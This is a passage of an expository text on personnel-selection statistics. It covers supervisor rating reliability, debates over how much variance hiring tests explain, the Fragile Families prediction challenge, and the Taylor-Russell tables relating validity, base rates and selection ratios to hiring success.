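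Newer estimates of how far supervisors agree in their ratings are higher than older ones. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found an average of .52 across 40 samples with 14,650 workers, and Shen and colleagues list five other estimates between .45 and .60. Sackett and colleagues used .60 for most of the revised list. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples, using a method that keeps a few large ones from dominating, and found .65. The figure was .57 for managers and .68 for other workers, and because of this gap the article advises against using one overall average. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also found .65 in the 22 samples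 where both raters directly supervised the worker. They think older estimates were too low because some studies paired the direct supervisor with a more senior leader.

When supervisors agree more closely in their ratings, the correction for rating error is smaller, so the tests' corrected validity is slightly lower. The ability test's corrected validity is .33 if the reliability of the ratings is .52, but only .30 if it is .65.

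The firm's interview correlates .40 with performance ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of .60. The interview accounts for 16 percent of the variance in the ratings, and rating error accounts for 40 percent. The other 44 percent comes from real differences in performance that the interview does not predict.

### Is only a quarter of a rating about the worker?

Some researchers put the ceiling much lower. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) divide the variance in ratings into three sources: the person rated, the rater, since some supervisors mark more generously than others, and the pairing, since a particular supervisor may value a particular way of working. In the studies they review, the person rated accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the variance, and they settle on 25. They argue that a test cannot predict the other 75 percent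 because applicants usually take it before meeting their future supervisor.

Their calculation for a test with an observed r of .20 goes like this:

1. The test accounts for .20², or 4 percent, of the variance in ratings.
2. Only 25 percent of that variance is open to prediction by any test.
3. So the test accounts for 4 ÷ 25, or 16 percent, of what a test could predict.

By the same steps, an ability test used for complex jobs (r = .32) explains about 10 percent of the total variance in ratings, but about 40 percent of the available quarter. Foster and colleagues combined published correlations for eight scales: an ability test, a structured interview, a measure of emotional intelligence and five personality scales. Together the scales explain 16.4 percent of the total variance, or about 66 percent of the available quarter. Foster and colleagues conclude that a couple of hours of testing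 already explains most of the variance that testing can explain. Designers of new tests should therefore concentrate on making them cheaper or less biased, since there may be little validity left to gain.

Oh and Le, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, agree that selection tests work better than people think but reject the calculation. Their main point is algebraic. The share of variance that belongs to the person rated is a form of reliability, so dividing a squared correlation by it gives the same answer as correcting the correlation in the usual way and then squaring it:

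r² ÷ reliability = (r ÷ √reliability)²

For an r of .30 and a reliability of .25, dividing r² by the reliability gives .36, and so does squaring the corrected correlation of .60. Foster and colleagues warn against statistical corrections, but their own method is the old correction with an unusually low reliability, which makes the correction very large. Oh and Le object that no meta-analysis supports a reliability of .25, and that many put the agreement between raters at .50 to .60. They also apply the same arithmetic to a test with an r of .60, which would "explain" 144 percent of the available variance.

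The 144 percent is less damaging than it sounds. If the reliability were .25, the ceiling would be .50, and an r of .60 could arise only by chance or if the interviewer later did the rating. The impossible percentage shows only that .25 and .60 are incompatible. The observed averages for single methods are mostly below .35, so the problem doesn't arise for Foster and colleagues. Oh and Le's doubts about the .25 itself are more serious.

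The gap between .25 and .60 probably has two sources. One large study that Foster and colleagues rely on pooled ratings from managers, peers and subordinates, who see different sides of a person's work and should agree less than two supervisors do. Their 25 percent also counts generous or harsh marking against the tests. But when one harsh supervisor rates everybody in a department, all the ratings fall equally and the ranking doesn't change. Foster and colleagues cite a rule that leaves out the rater's harshness or generosity when the aim is to rank people. In the same large study, about 30 percent of the variation in ratings came from the person rated, 30 from the rater, 12 from the pairing of the two and 28 from everything else. Without the rater's part, the person's share rises to about 43 percent.

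The last four columns of the table give the percentage of the predictable variance that a test, or the eight scales together, would account for. The table shows how much that percentage depends on the assumed reliability.

| Reliability | Ceiling on observed r | r = .20 | r = .40 | r = .60 | Eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .25 | .50 | 16% | 64% | 144% | 66% |
| .43 | .66 | 9% | 37% | 84% | 38% |
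| .52 | .72 | 8% | 31% | 69% | 32% |
| .60 | .77 | 7% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| .65 | .81 | 6% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

On the better-supported values in the last three rows, the eight scales account for between a quarter and a third of the predictable differences. Most of those differences therefore remain unexplained, and better tests might account for some of them.

Another objection is to the premise that tests predict only the person's share of the variance. In *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?*, Ozkum simulated 1,000 workers, using the correlations that Foster and colleagues published and the four shares given above. The eight scales explained 16.6 percent of the variance in the simulated ratings. Dividing that figure by the person's share, as Foster and colleagues do, implies that the scales explain about 56 percent of the person's component. When Ozkum predicted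 that component directly, the scales explained only 9.8 percent of it.

This simulation can't show what happens in real workplaces. Ozkum generated the four components from the overall rating, so the scales had some relation to all of them. The result shows that the ceiling calculation badly overstates the limit if its premise is false. Whether the premise is false depends on how firms match workers with supervisors. If they do it at random, a test taken beforehand cannot predict a supervisor's leniency or personal tastes. But if a firm sends its highest scorers to its most demanding manager, test scores will be related to leniency.

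Researchers also disagree about whether a supervisor's personal view of a worker is error. Foster and colleagues say it often isn't, because some people do work better for some bosses, and a sole proprietor wants to know how the applicant will do under that proprietor. Shen and colleagues reply that a hiring system exists to serve the organisation, so it should predict what different supervisors would agree on. When one owner will supervise the new worker for years, that owner's view is most of what matters, but a company that moves people between departments every eighteen months should care about what its supervisors would agree on.

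### What 160 teams could not predict

Even a flawless rating would reflect things that happened after the firm hired the person. Shen and colleagues mention support from coworkers, which correlates .24 with job performance in one meta-analysis and which nobody can know at the time of hire. We can learn little from hiring data about how much such things matter in total, because employers collect only a few facts about each applicant. Sociologists have tried to measure this for other outcomes, using far richer data.

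The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, tested the children, and spoke to teachers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017, before the age 15 data became available to outsiders. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

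The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families, so that they could build their models, and kept back the rest for scoring. Everyone predicted the same outcomes from the same data, and the organisers scored every entry in the same way:

score = 1 − (squared errors of the team's predictions ÷ squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

From 457 applicants, 160 teams finished, and many used machine learning. A score of 0 means a team did no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction.

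The best score was about .2 for material hardship and for grades, and about .05 for each of the other four outcomes. These scores correspond roughly to correlations of .45 and .22, about the range of the hiring methods in the revised list. Salganik and colleagues also built a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from age 9. The best entries beat this benchmark only slightly, and many did worse.

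The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth. Some families were easy for every team to predict, and a few, mostly those with outcomes far from the average, were hard for every team. The choice of method made little difference. It was unclear which team had won. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when researchers redrew the test set at random, the top model for grades changed more than half the time.

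Among the yes/no outcomes, job loss affected 21 percent of families in the training data, job training 23 percent and eviction only 6 percent. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) warns that scores for such outcomes are hard to compare when some are much rarer than others. The low score for eviction therefore doesn't show that eviction is harder to predict than a teenager's grades.

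### Why the forecasts missed

Two explanations for the low scores are easy to confuse. Children who look identical in the data may turn out differently, or the model may be wrong about how such children turn out on average. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show that the two add up exactly:

average squared error = variance among people who look identical + squared error in estimating their average

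Irreducible error is the part of prediction error that no method of analysis can reduce while the data and the outcome stay the same. The rest is learning error, which a better model or more cases could reduce. For example, a firm's interview score can't distinguish between applicants who all score 65, so differences in how they later perform are irreducible error for that interview, however the firm uses the score.

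The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to see where the irreducible error came from. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and the lead interviewer didn't know which were which. Some of what affected the children's grades could not have been recorded at age 9. Bella's father died after the age 9 survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella fell behind at school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75 against a predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

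In other cases the information existed, but the survey missed it or recorded it too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother's life was in disorder. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but her mother sometimes put her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's average was 1.25 against a predicted 2.71.

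Interviews like these can identify kinds of causes, but they can't measure how much of the total error each produces. People asked to explain a bad year will usually find an explanation, and some children with the same troubles must have kept their grades up. Still, the researchers looked for missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and they didn't find a small set of them; what mattered differed from family to family.

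Collecting more data would therefore help less than it may seem. Adding families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it could increase learning error because more quantities would have to be estimated from the same number of cases. A model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the contest supplied data on about 2,100 children.

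Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from the Challenge. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes the teams' similar errors as evidence that some people are systematically hard to predict, and calls this an intrinsic limitation. But all the teams had the same data, so they would make similar errors about anyone whose important circumstances were missing from it. No single team's method can explain the shared errors, but different data might reduce them.

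Freiesleben and Zezulka are more cautious, and I think the evidence is on their side.

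## Ways of stating how strong a predictor is

Employers will probably have to keep using predictors about as weak as today's, so it matters how they interpret the numbers. Because correlations have no unit and few people have a feel for what .31 means, researchers restate them in other terms. The same test can look nearly worthless in one form and quite useful in another.

The table states each of four correlations in five ways. The first three are the revised averages for unstructured interviews, ability tests and structured interviews. The fourth, .50, is close to the 1998 figure for both ability tests and structured interviews. These are corrected validities, so "performance" means performance free of rating error.

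| Measure | Question it answers | r = .19 | r = .31 | r = .42 | r = .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r squared | How much of the variance in performance does the predictor account for? | 4% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Hull's index | How much narrower is the forecast for one person? | 2% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Average gain | How far above the average applicant do the top tenth of scorers perform, in standard deviations? | .33 | .54 | .74 | .88 |
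| Two-person comparison | How often is the better scorer of two random applicants also the better performer? | 56 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 64 in 100 | 67 in 100 |
| Binomial display | If half the applicants passed a yes/no test and half were satisfactory, how many of those who passed would be satisfactory? | 59.5% | 65.5% | 71% | 75% |

### Variance explained and Hull's index

Both of the measures that make a predictor look weakest follow from the forecasting rule, expected performance = r × score. In standard units, scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of r and a variance of r². Performance has a variance of 1 in total, and the errors make up the rest:

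variance of performance (1) = variance of forecasts (r²) + variance of errors (1 − r²)

At r = .50 the test accounts for 25 percent of the variance and the errors for 75 percent. The errors then have a standard deviation of √.75, or .87. Someone who forecasts average performance for everybody makes errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the test has made the errors 13 percent smaller. In general:

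Hull's index = 1 − √(1 − r²)

Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024), in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction*, trace the index to the American psychologist Clark Hull, who included it in a 1928 textbook on aptitude testing and called it the percentage of forecasting efficiency. In *The Differentiation of Vocational Aptitude*, Hull (1930) told a meeting of vocational counsellors that most aptitude tests had correlations of .45 to .65, and that people naturally took those figures for the tests' efficiency. "Nothing could be more misleading," he said. He put the true efficiency at about 10 percent for a correlation of .45 and 25 percent for .65, and said that probably no set of tests had ever passed 30 percent. He wanted researchers to look beyond pencil-and-paper tests for new kinds of evidence, not to give up on testing.

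Piaget-Rossel and Rousson think statisticians neglected the index because nobody explained it well. They suggest giving each person's forecast as a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, and reading the index as the percentage by which the predictor narrows that range. Their example is the heights of 1,078 English fathers and sons from the late nineteenth century, where r is .50. The margin on a forecast of a son's height is 14.0 cm either way if the father's height is unknown and 12.15 cm if it is known. The forecast for the son of a 160 cm father runs from 156 to 181 cm, and for the son of a 180 cm father from 167 to 191 cm, so the two ranges largely overlap.

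Yet the sons of the 180 cm fathers are, on average, about 10 cm taller than the sons of the 160 cm fathers. The fathers' heights would be very useful to anyone who wanted a tall group of sons and didn't mind which sons were in it.

### What the employer gains on average

Hubert Brogden, a personnel researcher for the US Army, objected in 1946 that Hull's index measures errors of prediction, whereas selection mainly aims to find people who perform well. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) therefore measures a predictor by the gain in performance it brings, as a fraction of the gain from perfect selection.

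The gain follows from the forecasting rule in a few steps:

1. The forecast for one applicant is r × that applicant's score, in standard units.
2. Some of the people hired will do better than their forecasts and some worse. Over many hires these errors cancel out, so the average performance of the group is r × its average score.
3. If scores follow the bell curve, the average score of those hired depends only on the share the employer hires. It equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by that share. For the top tenth the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, where the height is .1755, and .1755 ÷ .10 is about 1.75.
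4. So the average gain from hiring the top tenth is 1.75 × r.

With an ability test at r = .31, the gain is .31 × 1.75 = .54 standard deviations, and with a perfect predictor (r = 1) it would be 1.75. (For exactly ten hires from 100 applicants, as in the firm's case, the average score is 1.73 instead of 1.75.) The ratio of the two gains is r, whether the employer hires one applicant in ten or one in two, because the average score cancels. A predictor with r = .31 therefore delivers 31 percent of the gain from perfect selection, although r² is about 10 percent. The gain is proportional to r rather than r² because it is a difference between two averages, and the slope of the forecasting line is r.

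Brogden's result assumes that performance is linearly related to scores and that the two have distributions of the same shape. It also assumes that a unit of performance is worth the same anywhere on the scale. That's reasonable when performance is the number of objects a worker produces. With ratings, the step from 2 to 3 would have to be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, and Brogden doubted that anyone could settle whether it is.

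When performance doesn't rise in a straight line with predictor scores, an employer with full records can directly calculate the fraction of the possible gain that the predictor achieves. In Brogden's worked example, 51 people have performance scores from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.0. The 12 people selected by the predictor average 4.91, and the 12 best performers average 6.02. Selecting by the predictor therefore gains .91 of a possible 2.02 points, or 45 percent.

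### The argument over squaring

Suppose a firm replaces an unstructured interview (validity .19) with a structured one (.42). On Brogden's measure, its gain from selection becomes 2.2 times as large. The variance explained rises about fivefold, from 4 to 18 percent, and so does Hull's index. For an employer filling many posts, measures based on the squared coefficient understate the value of each method and make the relative differences between methods look larger.

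Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring a correlation "actively misleading" and illustrate this with a coin game. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads, so the nickel pays 5 cents and the dime 10. Over the four possible results, the nickel's outcome correlates .447 with the total payoff and the dime's .894. The dime's correlation is twice the nickel's, which matches their values. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, which would suggest that dimes matter four times as much as nickels.

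People usually put the word "only" before the squared figure, and Funder and Ozer also suspect that they like it because it helps them disparage findings they dislike. Their example is Walter Mischel, who argued in 1968 that personality tests predict behaviour with correlations of at most .30, and so account for less than a tenth of the variance.

In personnel selection, Oh and Le raise the same objection to Foster and colleagues, who start their calculation by squaring the validity. A validity of .40 is twice one of .20, but squaring makes it look four times as large. Squaring also hides whether a correlation is positive or negative, and it puts every correlation up to about .23 in the category "5 percent or less", which would group the unstructured interview with handwriting analysis. Dawes also relied on squares in his answer to the Oregon dean, but the dean was right that the formula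 was only about twice as useful as the committee for choosing students.

Still, Funder and Ozer overstate the case, because squared correlations have their uses. In the coin game, the squares add up to 100 percent (20 plus 80), while the correlations add up to 1.34. Anyone who wants to divide the spread in performance among separate causes therefore has to work with variances. Squares are also used to combine predictors. Two unrelated tests with validities of .30 and .40 have a joint validity of .50, because .09 and .16 add up to .25, the square of .50. Squaring causes trouble when people use the result to judge how much a predictor is worth.

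Researchers disagree about which correlation counts as half of a perfect one. Hull wrote in 1923 that it is .71, which explains half the variance. Funder and Ozer put it at .50, and Piaget-Rossel and Rousson at .87, where the range around a forecast is half as wide as it would be without the predictor. An employer that wants half the gain of perfect selection needs a predictor with r = .50. To halve its uncertainty about each applicant, it would need .87, and no hiring method comes near that.

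### Chances out of 100

Many employers would sooner have a chance than a fraction of a standard deviation. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, adapted for correlations a measure that people can follow without statistical training. Take two applicants at random, and ask how likely it is that the one with the higher score will also perform better. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve and their plot forms an oval, the answer is:

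chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The chance that the better scorer is also the better performer is 50 in 100 when r = 0 and 100 in 100 when r = 1. For an ability test with r = .31 it is 60 in 100, so the better scorer is the worse performer 40 times in 100.

The two applicants have to be picked at random, and such pairs often have similar scores. An employer usually compares people who are further apart. If one applicant scores 65 on the firm's scale and another scores 45, which is two standard deviations lower, the higher scorer is the better performer about 68 times in 100 at the same r.

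According to *CL*, East Carolina University's teaching notes on the measure, the formula also gives the chance that someone with an above-average score will be an above-average performer. If fathers' and sons' heights correlate .40, a taller-than-average father has a 63 in 100 chance of having a taller-than-average son.

This second reading makes it possible to check the best-known display of this kind. Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, were annoyed by the habit of dismissing psychotherapy, with an average r of .32, as explaining "only 10% of the variance". Their binomial effect size display turns the same r into a rise in the success rate from 34 to 66 percent. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD) to Present the Magnitude*, set out the calculation:

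success rate with treatment = .50 + r/2
success rate without treatment = .50 − r/2

The formulas come from a hypothetical table of 200 people, of whom 100 get the treatment and 100 succeed. With those totals, r equals the difference between the success rates of the treated and untreated groups, so for r = .30 the rates must be 65 and 35 percent.

A hiring manager could easily read this as "65 percent of people who score above average on the test will be above-average workers", but Dunlap's formula gives 60 percent when r = .30. The display is right for a variable that has only two values, such as getting a drug or not. Test scores and job performance vary by degrees, and splitting each at the middle loses information, so two measures that correlate .30 before the split correlate only .19 after it. Funder and Ozer mention the gap between 65 and 60 percent in a footnote and suggest dividing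 100r by 3 instead of 2, which gives the lower figure.

The display also assumes a success rate of 50 percent, which causes a problem when the real rate is far from that. Funder and Ozer report that a correlation of .03 between taking aspirin and avoiding heart attacks corresponded to 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people, or less than one per hundred. For the same correlation, the display shows 51.5 against 48.5 percent, a difference of three per hundred and about four times the actual benefit. Thompson and Schumacker (1997), in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, conclude that the display adds little to the raw percentages where those exist. Rosenthal conceded that the raw percentages, or the ratio between them, are better when one outcome is much more common than the other, but defended the display as a standard way to picture a correlation.

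Randolph and Edmondson tell an anecdote in favour of the binomial effect size display that shows how it goes wrong. One of them tried to explain to people planning an after-school programme that such programmes had an average effect of r = .065. The planners were still puzzled after repeated explanations and diagrams, but seemed to understand when they saw the display, which showed 53.5 percent of students improving. But nobody knew what share of students had improved, and the display would have shown the same figure if the true share had been 10 percent or 90.

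Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) mention research in which people found chances of this kind more understandable and more useful than the usual statistics. That is a reason to use them, but a misleading chance is as easy to understand as a correct one. An employer with its own records can avoid this problem by counting how many people succeeded at each score level. Allred groups people by test score and charts the percentage in each group who succeed, defining success as more than 25 out of 50 points on performance. In the invented data, 79 percent of the highest scorers and 14 percent of the lowest succeed when r = .52, compared with 67 and 41 percent when r = .19. An employer without such records can use Taylor and Russell's 1939 tables, which allow for any hiring rate and any share of satisfactory applicants.

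### One at bat and a whole season

Defenders of weak predictors often cite a calculation about baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculates how much of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit, on a single turn at bat, comes from differences in skill between major league players. Batting averages, the share of turns that end in a hit, have a mean of about .270 and a standard deviation of .025, so skill has a variance of .025², or .000625. A single turn ends in a hit (1) or not (0), and an outcome that happens 27 percent of the time has a variance of .27 × .73, or .197. Skill therefore accounts for .000625 ÷ .197, or about a third of 1 percent, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .056.

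Abelson didn't believe the figure at first. He asked the psychology faculty and graduate students at Yale to estimate it, and the median of 61 answers was 25 percent, about 75 times too high. Only one person guessed too low. James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, wrote in a 1986 draft that differently worded questions might have led to quite different guesses. He found Abelson's own surprise more worrying, because single yes-or-no events are always hard to predict.

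The result is easier to accept over a full season. Luck on one turn has little to do with luck on the next, so it averages out, while skill stays the same. Funder and Ozer give a typical season as 550 turns at bat. The variance due to luck in a player's season average is then .197 ÷ 550, or about .00036, and skill accounts for 64 percent of the differences between players' averages. The correlation rises from .056 for a single turn to .80 for a season. Teams benefit even more from skill, because a run usually takes several hits close together.

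The tiny figure is the relevant one for a manager choosing a substitute batter for one crucial turn. Abelson calculates that even if the manager could always choose between an excellent hitter (.320) and a poor one (.220), skill would explain only 1.3 percent of the variance in the result. The manager should still send in the better hitter, who will fail most of the time but gets 32 hits in 100 turns instead of 22.

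The baseball example does not show that a weak test must matter a great deal for a single hire, even if a worker has thousands of "turns at bat". The validity coefficient already reflects performance over time, because a supervisor's yearly rating sums up months of work. An r of .31 with that rating therefore corresponds to the .80 in baseball, not the .056. Abelson also warns that variables which are already summaries, such as measures of personality traits, should not be expected to explain more over time.

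The errors also differ in whether they cancel out over time. A batter's luck changes with each at-bat, but much of what an ability test misses about an applicant, such as diligence or a bad temper, is a lasting trait whose effect doesn't cancel out with more years in the job. The financial gain can still grow, since a worker who produces a little more each year produces much more over ten years, but the employer is no more certain of having picked the right person.

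The errors do cancel across different hires. With an ability test at r = .31, a single hire from the top tenth of scorers has about a 71 in 100 chance of performing better than the average applicant. For the average performance of ten such hires, the chance is about 96 in 100. An employer that takes on hundreds of people a year can therefore count on the gain. A family business that hires one bookkeeper in a decade has the same expected gain per hire, but is much closer to the position of the manager with one substitute to send in.

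Funder and Ozer apply Abelson's reasoning more widely. They imagine a student who has 20 conversations a day and whose agreeableness correlates only .05 with the success of each one. After about four weeks she would have had as many conversations as a player has turns at bat, and her agreeableness should have a noticeable effect on her popularity. They accept that some effects don't accumulate, because people get used to things or compensate for them, and say that psychologists have rarely worked out which effects do.

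### "Small", "medium" and "large"

A simpler way to state a predictor's strength is to label its correlation. The psychologist Jacob Cohen called correlations of .10, .30 and .50 small, medium and large, for researchers who had no better guide when planning a study. According to Funder and Ozer, he later regretted it. They ask what a "small" correlation is small compared to. Three famous social psychology experiments, on obedience, helping strangers and changing people's attitudes, had effects equivalent to correlations of .36 to .42. Critics at the time were dismissing personality tests because their correlations with behaviour seldom passed .40, a value within that range.

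Funder and Ozer propose, half in jest, replacement labels for correlations: .05 is very small, .10 small, .20 medium, .30 large, and .40 or more very large and "likely to be a gross overestimate". They based these labels partly on surveys of published work. In one survey of 708 meta-analytic averages from social and personality psychology, the typical correlation was .19.

A 2023 proposal sets similar benchmarks for hiring, in response to practitioners' fears that the lower validities in the revised list would make tests harder to sell. It draws on nearly 8,000 correlations between attitudes and behaviour in two leading journals of applied and personnel psychology. A quarter of them were below .07, half below .16 and three quarters below .29, and the proposal uses these values as the benchmarks for small, medium and large. An ability test's validity of .31 then counts as large, where Cohen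 would have called it medium.

The comparison is generous. Correlations between attitudes and behaviour show, for example, how well job satisfaction goes with what people do at work, and an employer choosing between tests isn't considering hiring on job satisfaction. By these benchmarks the unstructured interview, at .19, counts as medium, although it is close to the bottom of the revised list. The published figures may also be too high to use as benchmarks. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes* (2019) finds that journals' preference for positive results has greatly inflated them, and that fields of psychology differ too much for any common benchmark. Primbs and colleagues (2022) worry that general defences of small effects could justify every small effect, and want researchers to judge effect sizes relative to something specific.

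Comparisons with medicine have the same weakness. Funder and Ozer cite r = .11 for antihistamines against a runny nose and .14 for ibuprofen against pain, and the 2023 proposal uses these drugs to show that hiring tests are as good as remedies people trust. But a wrong hire is harder to undo than a pill that doesn't work, since the patient can take another the next day. The correlations being compared also need to be of the same kind. The structured interview's .42 is a corrected validity, and the average correlation before any correction was .32. Under Funder and Ozer's labels, .32 is a large effect, while they would suspect .42 of being too high to be true.

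## Base rates and selection ratios: how many of those hired turn out well

A firm that knows only its test's r can't predict what share of its new workers will turn out well. That also depends on what share of the applicants would be satisfactory (the base rate) and what share the firm has to hire (the selection ratio). Taylor and Russell, of the Western Electric Company, combined these three numbers in their 1939 paper *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*. They thought that Hull's index had caused "unwarranted pessimism" about hiring tests, though they noted that Hull had mentioned the importance of the selection ratio in a footnote to his textbook.

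### Two cut-offs and four groups

Picture every applicant as a point on a chart, with the test score along the bottom and later job performance up the side. The firm draws a vertical line at the lowest score it will accept and a horizontal line at the lowest performance it counts as satisfactory. The two lines divide the points into four groups:

- A: hired, and satisfactory
- B: hired, and unsatisfactory
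- C: turned away, and would have been unsatisfactory
- D: turned away, but would have been satisfactory

The three shares are then:

base rate = (A + D) ÷ everyone
selection ratio = (A + B) ÷ everyone
success ratio = A ÷ (A + B)

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, notes that doctors and statisticians call the success ratio the positive predictive value. In medicine, this is the share of people who test positive who have the condition.

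In Taylor and Russell's main example, half the applicants would be satisfactory, the firm hires the 30 percent who score best, and the test's validity coefficient is .50. Of those hired, 74 percent succeed. A worthless test would give 50 percent and a perfect one 100 percent, so this test achieves almost half of the possible improvement, although its value on Hull's index is 13 percent.

### Ten posts and a varying number of good applicants

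Take the firm with 100 applicants and 10 posts again, keep its scales for scores and ratings, and give it a test with r = .30, about the revised average for ability tests. The success ratio follows in four steps:

1. Hiring the top tenth puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the average score, at about 63.
2. If the base rate is 50 percent, the line for satisfactory performance runs through the average rating, 3.0.
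3. When the points form an oval cloud with r = .30, about 7.1 of every 100 lie above both lines.
4. The success ratio is 7.1 ÷ 10, or 71 percent.

A lottery would give the firm five good workers on average, and the test gives it seven.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 applicants would be satisfactory. The second line moves up to a rating of about 3.64, and far fewer points lie above both. Rounded to whole people, the average result is:

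| | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Turned away | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The exact success ratio is 22 percent, about double what random selection would achieve. Still, nearly four in five of the people the firm hires do not turn out well, and it turns away about eight of the ten good applicants. Good applicants are more likely to clear the cut-off (about 22 percent do, against 9 percent of the others), but there are nine times as many of the others, so they fill most of the posts.

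A much better test doesn't change this much. At r = .50, higher than the average for any method in the revised list, the success ratio is 32 percent. The firm now hires three good workers instead of two and still turns away seven others. For half its hires to succeed, it would need a test with r of about .75.

The employer could improve its success ratio more by attracting better applicants than by using a better test. If 20 in every 100 applicants would be satisfactory, the original test with r = .30 gives a success ratio of 37 percent, which is higher than the better test gives with the weaker pool. Attracting more applicants of the same quality helps much less. With 200 people competing for the ten posts, the success ratio rises only from 22 to 25 percent.

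These are averages, and the results for a group of only ten hires can differ from them. The software guide treats the number of good workers in a small group like the number of heads in a series of weighted coin tosses. At a success ratio of 71 percent, about one firm in eight would still end up with five or fewer good workers, no more than a lottery would produce on average. At 22 percent, about one firm in twelve would have none, compared with one in three under a lottery.

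### When the firm must hire nearly everyone

If the firm has 90 posts for its 100 applicants, the test barely helps. With a base rate of 50 percent, a test with a validity of .30 raises the success ratio only to 52 percent. The firm can turn away just ten people, so even a perfect test would leave it with all 50 good applicants and 40 bad ones, a success ratio of 56 percent.

The table gives Taylor and Russell's figures for both situations. Picking by lottery would give a success ratio equal to the base rate.

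| Base rate | Hires 10%, r = .30 | Hires 10%, r = .50 | Hires 90%, r = .30 | Hires 90%, r = .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% | 37% | 52% | 21% | 22% |
| 50% | 71% | 84% | 52% | 54% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 91% | 92% |

A choosy firm with a mediocre test may therefore do better than a less choosy firm with an excellent one. Taylor and Russell compare two firms, each with a base rate of 50 percent. The first uses a test with r = .50 and hires 20 percent of its applicants, and 78 percent of its hires succeed. The second has a perfect test but hires 65 percent. For every 100 applicants, it hires all 50 who would succeed and 15 who would not, so 77 percent of its hires succeed.

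They add that below a validity of about .70, each further cut in the selection ratio raises the success ratio more than the last. A weak test keeps raising the success ratio as the firm hires a smaller share of applicants, but a perfect test stops doing so once the firm hires no more people than there are good applicants, because every hire is already satisfactory.

### What the model takes for granted

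Taylor and Russell calculated their tables from published figures for the bivariate normal distribution, so the tables hold only if scores and performance each follow a bell curve and form an oval when plotted against each other. The success ratio depends on how many people in that plot both score above the hiring cut-off and perform well. Allred's two invented data sets both had an r of .65, but they would give different success ratios at the same cut-offs because their high scorers differed in how reliably they performed. The software guide advises anyone with skewed data to repeat the calculation under other assumptions.

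The model also requires someone to decide which workers count as satisfactory. In the firm's case, the base rate would be 50 percent if a rating of 3.0 were good enough, and 10 percent if the firm required 3.64. The success ratio for the same ten people would then be 71 percent or 22 percent, although their average rating would be 3.26 in both cases. A low base rate may reflect a poor pool or a demanding employer, and a success ratio means little to someone who doesn't know which. The formula for the average gain avoids this problem because it has no pass mark, but it can't be used to estimate how many hires will fall short of a standard that the work itself imposes.

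A third assumption is that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. If half decline, regardless of their scores, the firm has to make 20 offers to fill 10 posts. This raises its effective selection ratio to 20 percent and, at a base rate of 50 percent, lowers its success ratio from 71 to 67 percent. The success ratio falls further if the highest scorers decline more often because they have better alternatives.

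The assumption most likely to mislead an employer is that applicants would perform as well as present staff. An employer can't see how its rejected applicants would have performed, so Taylor and Russell used the share of satisfactory workers among present staff as the base rate. But if the firm's old hiring method had any value, its staff are better than its applicants. Suppose 50 percent of the staff are satisfactory but only 30 percent of applicants would be. Based on the tables, the firm would expect 71 percent of its hires to be satisfactory, but only 50 percent would be. It might conclude that the new test is useless, even though only 30 percent would have been satisfactory without it.

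### When a valid test makes more mistakes than no test

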